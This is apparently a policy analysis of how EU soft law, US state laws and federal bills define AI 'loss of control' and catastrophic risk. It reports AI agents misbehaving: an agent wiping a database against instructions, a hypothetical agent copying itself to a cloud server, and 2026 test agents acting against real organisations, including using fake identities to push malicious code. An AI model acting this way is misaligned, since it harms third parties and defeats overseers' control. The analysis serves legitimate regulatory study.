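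These procedures are demanding, but each company sets its own tiers, so two signatories could use the same definition of loss of control and reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. Common tiers would prevent this, but setting them would have required knowing which test results indicate danger, and researchers do not yet agree on that.

### The Code's legal force

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Providers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply.

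Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code drawn up under Article 56 to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A signatory to the Code can offer its adherence only as evidence, which the AI Office may find insufficient. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

In *EU's AI Code of Practice*, written for the British trade association techUK, Maiziere (2025) said that adherence to the Code could provide a presumption of conformity. Schwab and colleagues conclude that it does not, and a recital of the Digital Omnibus has since confirmed their conclusion.

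The Omnibus also removed a stronger power, under which the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU (Article 56). The Act did not explain what general validity would mean for a company that had refused to sign, but it was the most direct way to extend the Code's definition of loss of control to every provider without a new vote in the European Parliament. According to Schwab and colleagues, the stated reason for deleting the power was that codes "have limited legal effect". That is a fair description of the Code as it stands, but general validity might have given it more legal effect.

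The definition does not directly bind companies that have not signed the Code. Such a company could argue that loss of control isn't a systemic risk under Article 3(65), perhaps because an escaped model would not spread through the value chain. But it would have to persuade the AI Office, which supported the drafting of the Code, and the Code already treats loss of control as a systemic risk.

European standards bodies could give the definition more weight by including it in a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues found that none existed by July 2026. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the Code as a possible bridge to such a standard and noted that signatories would need to sign any updates. If the drafters later revised the definition under that requirement, companies could be committed to different versions.

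### Whether control has to be gone for good

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly than the Code does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the report's 2025 definition with the Code's. The report's definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition likewise limits the term to situations where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. The Code's definition doesn't mention difficulty of reversal, which the Code lists only as one of six "contributing" characteristics of systemic risks in general.

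Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research illustrate the difference with a 2025 incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They argue that the Code's definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The report's definition does not cover it, because people regained control easily.

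They are right about the report, but their reading of the Code needs qualifying because its recitals require readers to resolve doubts about the listed risks in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, which one wiped database does not have. The incident is better described as evidence about a systemic risk, and a signatory whose model caused it would have to consider it when assessing the model.

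Bengio was also one of the chairs who led the drafting of the Code, so the difference between the two texts isn't due to entirely separate groups of experts. But his group dealt with technical safeguards, while another, under Matthias Samwald, dealt with risk assessment. The two texts also have different purposes. Scientists describing a possible catastrophe can leave out minor failures, but a regulator needs to act before the loss of control becomes irreversible.

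Most of the other definitions that Stix and colleagues collected are closer to the report's. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, adds "catastrophic and existential risks". The research organisation RAND requires only a failure of human oversight with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" results. Definitions also differ on how capable the AI must be. Some apply only to superintelligence, whereas Stuart Russell's applies to a "sufficiently capable machine".

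China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by a national standards committee in September 2025, is soft law like the Code, and preventing loss of control is one of its principles. The first version, from 2024, described a future in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. That scenario is closer to the report's concern than to a wiped database, and it gives the machine's own aims a larger role than most Western definitions do.

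Definitions from older industries offer little help. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean a car skidding, an aircraft leaving its flight path, an explosive chain reaction in a reactor, or radioactive material being misplaced. None of these definitions had to account for a machine that might resist correction.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

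Stix and colleagues separate the first two grades at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least that much in losses. On their scale from 0 to 100, an event's position is 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(5.5 × 10^14), where $5.5 × 10^14 is their estimate for human extinction. The threshold falls at 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or about 62. Because the scale is logarithmic, a loss of $14 million, one hundredth of the threshold, still scores about 48.

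The grades rest on fairly little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 of these, including four that end in extinction, were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The cheapest would cost about $30 billion, far above the threshold, so no scenario from the literature falls into the deviation grade.

The graph has two axes, severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so in practice the axes measure one thing. Their method would classify a program that does little damage but that nobody can remove from the internet as a deviation, even though it is highly persistent and hard to contain. They accept that cost may be an imperfect measure and present the boundaries as aids to intuition. They also leave out human disempowerment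 because it is too uncertain to price. The taxonomy therefore has no obvious place for a future in which people survive but never regain control, which is what many readers would most naturally take "loss of control" to mean.

The grades are still useful, because they let an official treat a wiped database as an early warning without calling it a catastrophe. A single threshold would either raise false alarms or miss everything short of disaster. A legislature could impose a duty to report at the lowest grade and a duty to stop at the next, though it would need a better measure than cost.

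The *Playbook* also differs from the Code on prevention. It says researchers understand the relevant capabilities too poorly to base policy on them, and recommends controlling where people use a system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. The Code relies mainly on tiers of capability, although it does tell signatories to consider tools and human oversight. Permissions are easier to check than capabilities, but the business that uses a model usually sets them, whereas the Code applies to the model's developer.

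### One case under five definitions

*The Missing Boundary*, a research paper from September 2026, takes yet another approach. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control by three conditions:

1. An agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised.
2. The action changes something that people outside the agent can observe.
3. No safeguard interrupts the change.

Under this definition, the agent's intentions don't matter, and an attempt that a safeguard blocks doesn't count. An investigator can therefore apply it using system logs, without having to establish what the model intended.

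To compare these definitions, suppose a shipping company runs an agent on its own servers to process bookings overnight. The staff have told it never to open accounts with outside suppliers. One night the servers slow down, so the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, copies itself there and continues with the bookings. In the morning the staff switch off the original, but the copy keeps running. Finding and deleting it takes nine days and costs $3 million. Nobody is hurt, and judging by the logs, the agent seems to have been only finishing its task.

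| Definition | Severity | Duration | Reversibility | Intent | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | no minimum in the definition, but the risk must be systemic | not mentioned | can be reversible | may be a cause, not required | fits the wording, but too small to be systemic |
| International AI Safety Report | not stated in the 2025 wording | lasting, by implication | no clear way back | not required | probably not loss of control |
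| Stix and colleagues | about $1.4 billion separates the lower grades | counted through cost | from easy to contain to permanent | not required | deviation |
| *The Missing Boundary* | any observable effect | a moment is enough | irrelevant | irrelevant | loss of control from the first night |
| Schwab and colleagues, working definition | no minimum | not mentioned | can be reversible | resisting oversight is enough, but not required | loss of control |

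The Code and *The Missing Boundary* differ most if the attempt fails. If the cloud provider had rejected the new account, nothing outside would have changed, so there would be no loss of control under *The Missing Boundary*. If the developer had signed the Code, it would still have to consider what the attempt revealed about its model, including any near miss. *The Missing Boundary* aims to help researchers count failures consistently, while the Code aims to warn regulators of future failures.

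The definition in *The Missing Boundary* also depends on the operator having said clearly what the agent may do. If the staff had told the agent only to keep bookings moving, it would be hard to say whether opening an account was authorised. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm, so a single unauthorised calendar entry would count as loss of control. A statute that copied the definition would need to add a threshold.

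None of the five definitions requires intent, and Stix and colleagues give a good reason for leaving it out. They expect that some AI systems would still malfunction even if researchers solved the alignment problem, and a malfunction can do as much damage as a hostile plan. Leaving intent out also means courts don't have to decide whether a machine can have it. But an agent that copied itself specifically to avoid being switched off would get the same answers in the table as one that was finishing its bookings, even though most safety researchers would find the first far more alarming.

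### How rarely rules name the risk

Outside the United States and China, few governments have written any of these definitions into their rules. In Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions, eleven provisions on risk assessment mention loss of control, eleven mention help with weapons of mass destruction, 21 mention cyber risks and 21 mention fundamental rights. Five of the eleven provisions on loss of control apply before a model's release, all in EU instruments. Under another four, a public authority carries out the assessment. South Korea has binding duties that apply before release, but its framework act doesn't mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

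Schwab and colleagues probably missed few such provisions in the texts they examined. They included instruments with a provision on loss of control even if the rest of the text concerned AI in general, because they considered loss of control closely tied to advanced general-purpose AI. They used the broad working definition in the table, which draws on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and also covers systems that recursively improve themselves, even if those systems remain obedient. A narrower definition would probably have produced an even lower count. However, they excluded military instruments, in which governments may say more about control.

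Rules that prohibit or restrict AI show how differently governments express the same concern. Schwab and colleagues found four formulations:

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Would it apply to the booking agent? |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people | Probably not, since it did neither |
| New South Wales, Australia | limits on self-replication, and a real-time kill switch | Yes, if a state agency used it |
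| India | people must approve critical autonomous actions | Only if opening an account is "critical" |
| EU Code of Practice | developers must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Depends on the developer's own tiers |

The four have no threshold or trigger in common. Weyland's finding about policy diffusion would roughly predict this, since governments had a general principle to adopt but no finished definition that they all accepted. The differences also make it hard to build an international ban from existing national rules. An agreement on kill switches would require nothing new of New South Wales, but the Emirates would have to start from an ethical principle that does not mention kill switches.

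Provisions on testing whether people can stop an AI system are rarer still. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only four (about 3%) mention controllability testing, which checks whether someone can stop or override a system and whether the system resists, while 21 mention safety testing. One of the four is in India's guidelines. The other three are in the 2026 New South Wales framework, which state agencies must follow. It includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation.

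The EU isn't among them, even though its Code defines loss of control partly by the ability to shut a model down. The mapping found no EU provision that names a shutdown test. The Code does require signatories to test for loss of control with state-of-the-art methods, and a careful developer would presumably include a shutdown test. But a developer could test its model for deception, planning and self-replication and report the results to the AI Office without checking whether the model stops when told to.

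## Loss of control and catastrophic risk in US state laws and federal bills, 2024–2026

The EU's voluntary code of practice defines loss of control, but California's SB 53, a binding 2025 law on frontier models, uses the phrase without defining it. New York and Illinois adopted almost the same wording in 2026. Members of Congress have proposed federal versions that treat loss of control quite differently, and at least one would also override state laws.

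### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The wording grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Wiener said the bill would codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, quoted a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

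The bill's definitions did not use that phrase. The central term in the copy kept by a database of AI laws, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), is "critical harm". Reportable safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but only if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

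Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, put most weight on transparency and reporting. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to reflect the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The experts also recommended independent audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California nor New York kept an audit requirement.

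Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents. It has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

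| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central term | "critical harm" | "catastrophic risk" |
| People harmed | "mass casualties", no number | more than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | at least $500 million | more than $1 billion |
| Number of events | a "series of cyberattacks" can count | "a single incident" |
| Human role | "limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | "no meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision |
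| Control | unrequested autonomous behaviour, as a safety incident | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Open-ended category | "other grave harms" of comparable severity | none |
| Models covered | over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | over 10^26 operations |

Most of these changes narrow the definition. SB 1047 could have covered an agent whose operator skims its log once a day, because the agent works with limited oversight. Under SB 53, its developer could argue that the daily check is meaningful oversight. SB 53 also drops the open-ended category, so it misses disasters that fit none of its listed behaviours. For example, a model that helps run a power grid under close supervision might make an error that kills hundreds of people. The error falls outside the definition because the model hasn't helped with a weapon, committed an unsupervised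 crime or evaded anyone's control. But SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 on control, because evading control is now one of the behaviours that define the risk.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above one of the two thresholds. The work can be developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

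1. provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
3. evades the control of its developer or user

The thresholds are precise. More than 50 serious injuries are enough, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation, but SB 53 doesn't, so its dollar threshold will slowly fall in real terms.

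The single-incident rule is harder to apply. Suppose a model that manages two chemical plants stops obeying its operators and releases toxic gas at each plant, a week apart, seriously injuring 30 people each time. The 60 injuries exceed the threshold if the releases count as one incident, but neither release exceeds it alone. SB 53 doesn't specify where one incident ends and the next begins. A regulator could argue that the incident is the model's evasion of control and that both releases result from it. The rule matters particularly for loss of control, because copies of an escaped model could cause many small harms over several months without ever causing a large one.

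The weapons clause excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer whose model gives instructions for making a toxin therefore can't claim the exclusion by showing only that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The second clause makes intent relevant, unlike the definitions of loss of control in the EU's code and elsewhere. Killing someone is usually murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind. If an unsupervised agent gives 60 patients the wrong dose of a drug, a court would have to imagine a human doing the same thing and then decide that human's state of mind. An honest mistake wouldn't be murder. SB 1047 covered more cases because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

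"Evading" also suggests active avoidance. A model that hides a copy of itself from its developer clearly evades control. It is less clear whether a model does so when an ordinary software fault prevents anyone from stopping it, a case the EU's code would cover. Read literally, the words "developer or user" also mean that a model evades the user's control when it follows its developer's rules and refuses the user's order. The thresholds for deaths and damage keep this from mattering in ordinary cases.

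### How New York and Illinois adopted the wording

Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's model, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports.

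Lawyers' summaries of New York's RAISE Act give different casualty figures because the state had two texts within about three months. The earlier bill covered "critical harm", which *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* also describes that version. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that whole article of the General Business Law and replaces it with one that uses "catastrophic risk" and sets the figure at "more than fifty people". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the new figure correctly, and it is the one that will apply to developers when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

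Illinois legislators had been copying California for longer. House Bill 3506 repeated SB 1047's finding about AI that is "not properly subject to human controls", and Senate Bill 3261 repeated SB 53's findings almost word for word. A third bill, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), reused California's short title and adapted its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, as "ILCompute".

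The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk differs from California's only in how numbers are written.

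| Clause | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Catastrophic risk | over 50 people or $1 billion | same | same |
| Definition of loss of control | none | none | none |
| Loss of control in the findings | yes | no | no findings |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
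| Independent audit | no | no | every year |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Local AI rules | overrides those on catastrophic risk from frontier developers | silent | reserves frontier models to the state |

All three laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

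Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard. Illinois's anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, matches the one in California's SB 53, although the article describes it as going beyond California's approach. The more important difference is Illinois's annual audit, which checks whether a developer has complied with its duties, including its own framework, but not whether the framework's limits on risk are sensible.

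Galton's problem is not a concern here, since the common source is known and officials said they were aligning with it. Learning explains little, because California's law had been in force for less than three months when New York amended its own, and California's first annual reports on its law aren't due until 2027. Competition fits better, because the largest developers operate nationally and gain from a single definition, and a governor who worries about driving AI companies away can point out that California imposes the same duties. Campaign groups also helped. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors, which in California means the organisations that promoted it.

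### When a loss of control must be reported

The phrase "loss of control" appears in the three laws' definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state. Any of four events qualifies:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. "loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury
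4. the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

None of the laws defines "loss of control". A court would probably not treat it as another name for "evading the control", because courts usually assume that legislators who use different words mean different things. Loss of control could then include a software fault, as in the EU's code. A court might also look at the code or the International AI Safety Report, but their definitions differ on whether an event counts as loss of control only if people are unable to regain control.

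The injury condition makes the missing definition less important, since investigators can usually establish whether someone was hurt. But it also excludes the cases that would serve best as warnings. Suppose a model fails to follow its developer's commands for a week and destroys $900 million worth of data, but nobody is hurt. The damage is below $1 billion, so the developer doesn't have to report the incident unless the model deceived it in the way the fourth event describes. If the model had also broken one technician's wrist, the developer would have had to report it. A model that copies its weights to an outside server doesn't trigger a report either, unless it causes an injury or deceives its developer, not just a customer, in that same way.

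Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their frameworks must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". An official might therefore learn about a worrying tendency from a summary before any reportable incident occurs.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses slightly different definitions, which cover any foundation model, even one below the 10^26 threshold, though the employer must still be a frontier developer. Under them, theft of weights can count if it damages only property, but loss of control still requires death or bodily injury.

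California's legislators also named loss of control in a finding, the state's rough equivalent of an EU recital. The finding lists it with hacking and biological attacks as a catastrophic risk from "malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's legislators copied that sentence only as far as "catastrophic risks", which leaves out loss of control, and Illinois enacted no findings. A Californian judge therefore has some evidence that legislators thought of loss of control as a malfunction, while judges in the other two states would have to look to California's law for that evidence.

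### Which words came from companies and which were new

In another of SB 53's findings, California's legislature credits major developers with having "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as a best practice, but adds that not all of them report enough. Meta had published a document called *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The contents that SB 53 requires in these frameworks also resemble company policies and the pledges companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, especially in their use of capability thresholds, mitigations and protection for model weights. Wiener's description of SB 1047 as codifying existing commitments fits this part of SB 53 even better.

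Companies had used "catastrophic risk" since 2023, but for much larger disasters. Anthropic's first safety policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and OpenAI's also mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold of $1 billion is at least a hundred times lower. A company can't simply reuse an assessment based on its old definition, because a disaster that kills 200 people might be below the company's threshold but well above California's.

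Other wording came from governments. SB 1047 adapted the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system, and California and New York kept that version in their definitions of "artificial intelligence model". This version keeps "explicit or implicit objectives" but drops the list of outputs. Illinois refers to the definition in a state law about digital voices and likenesses. All three states' laws define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 used both quoted phrases, including the slightly odd "distinctive", but the final AI Act dropped the term "foundation model". Unless the Parliament and the states drew on a common source, a definition that the EU abandoned has become binding law in the United States.

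The threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, which also gave evasion of human control as an example of a dangerous ability. Inside Global Tech observed in 2024 that SB 1047 drew on the order's concepts. Training after the original run also counts towards the threshold, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

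It is less clear who is responsible when a small company fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. In California and New York, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so the small company is probably exempt. Illinois shortened the definition to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Since those specifications include the original training run, an official could argue that the small company is covered.

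The most distinctive legal parts of SB 53, which determine when a developer has duties, seem to be the legislature's own work. They include the 50-person threshold, the single-incident rule, the short list of crimes and the injury condition. None of these comes from the 2023 company policies or from SB 1047.

### How outside standards can enter

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't adopt any particular standard. Illinois uses the same words, while New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this. A developer could presumably comply by explaining why it follows few standards.

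But a developer that adopts a standard takes on a legal risk, because all three states can fine it for violating its own framework. Suppose a company writes the EU code's definition of loss of control into its framework and promises to stop using any model that meets that definition. If the company then keeps using such a model, California can fine it up to $1 million, even though no California statute contains the definition. In this way, soft law can become enforceable against one company at a time. The drawback is that this risk may lead a cautious legal department to prefer a vague framework to a precise one.

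Federal guidance can enter state law more directly. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text instead, and if it does, failing to meet that text violates state law. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that opt in. In California and New York, following the federal text replaces only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois, it can replace compliance with the whole act, but the federal text must also require independent audits.

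SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider technical developments and widely accepted international standards, and align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. It can't change the definitions itself, so SB 53 keeps less of soft law's flexibility than the EU AI Act, whose computing threshold the European Commission can update.

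California's review of definitions doesn't cover "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control". If international experts agreed on a definition of loss of control next year, California's department would have no specific duty to recommend it. An earlier Illinois bill, summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), also included a review of definitions. SB 315 replaced this with a yearly report, starting in 2029, that can recommend changes to any part of the act. New York requires a similar report from 2028 and lets the responsible office write rules to implement the law. That office could arguably define loss of control without waiting for the legislature.

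### Three federal bills

On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would make developers of models above 10^26 operations take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", including a "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system produces such a scenario if it does any of these things:

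1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
3. changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
4. operates beyond its intended scope
5. pursues goals different from the intended ones
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

This is the most detailed definition of loss of control in the American bills and laws discussed here, but it is very broad. A chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 would meet it, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions. Only the last item requires harm. Unlike the EU's code, which defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, the bill defines it by the system's behaviour. An operator who notices the misbehaviour and switches the system off at once has arguably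 never lost control, but the event would still meet the bill's definition. This breadth matters little in a testing programme, where officials want to record small deviations, but the definition would work badly as a trigger for reports or fines.

The bill also separately defines "scheming behavior" to cover an AI system that deceives people by hiding its abilities and objectives or trying to subvert a shutdown. Although the bill uses some of the newest terms in AI safety, its definition of AI repeats the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the 2020 federal act, which took it from the OECD's 2019 text. The OECD has since replaced that definition, partly because systems can have objectives nobody wrote down. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

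The 22 July 2026 text of Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* stays much closer to the state laws. It keeps their thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the clause on evading control. It adds cyber weapons to the first behaviour and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". The larger change is in the list of critical safety incidents, where the entry "Loss of control of such model" omits the state laws' condition about death or bodily injury.

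A developer would have to report such an event within 72 hours, even if it hurt nobody, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day that a violation continued. The developer of the model that destroyed $900 million worth of data would now clearly have to report it. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control either, and the definition matters far more without the injury condition. A developer following the EU code's wording might report a model that ignored a stop command for ten minutes, while one following the International AI Safety Report's might report nothing until there was no clear way to regain control.

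The bill would also require licensed outside organisations to assess the very largest developers. They would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. A 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for example, is an expected loss of $100 million, and the anticipated benefits of a commercially successful model could easily exceed that. The outcome would depend heavily on the estimated probability, which for loss of control is close to guesswork.

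The AI Kill Switch Act would attach a stronger consequence to loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, a duty that California dropped after SB 1047. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, including a loss-of-control event. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion protects honest testing, but testing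 is also where developers are most likely to first see a dangerous model misbehave.

### Pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a federal law that displaces state rules on the same subject. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The effect of pre-emption on the state wording would depend on what Congress put in its place.

If Congress enacted definitions like those in the FRONTIER Act and displaced the state ones, most of California's definition of "catastrophic risk" would become national law. States could no longer revise it, and California's annual review would lose most of its purpose. A wider reporting duty would apply to loss of control. But the OECD's newer definition of AI would disappear from this part of Californian and New York law, because the FRONTIER Act takes its definition from the 2020 federal act, which refers to "human-defined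 objectives". The bill also lets the responsible official raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

Congress could also pre-empt the state laws without defining loss of control or catastrophic risk. Developers would then have no duty under state law to report loss of control, and their frameworks would again be voluntary. Pre-empting only the state rules that conflict with federal ones would be less drastic, but developers would still have to follow several laws.

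Critics worry that even a good federal law could stop further progress. When legislators presented another bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn a floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling", ArcaMax reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed pre-emption.

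Not all supporters of strict rules want California's text to become the national one either. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Illinois's audits partly address this problem, and the FRONTIER Act would go further by having outside organisations judge whether safeguards are adequate. These two later texts improve on SB 53, so the objection to fixing its wording nationally is stronger now than in 2025.

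The federal government can also weaken SB 53 without passing a law. The act doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract prohibited a company from disclosing anything about a model's behaviour, the company could argue that it didn't have to report a loss of control to California, even if someone had died as a result.

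## What the legal definitions cover when applied to the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents attacked outside organisations several times without being instructed to. Two of these incidents are particularly good tests of the reporting rules in EU and Californian law, and neither clearly triggered a duty to report. In May, agents from OpenAI uploaded malicious files to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. In July, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

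### The two incidents

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

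AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that its own choices contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, for example, a faulty task description led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits.

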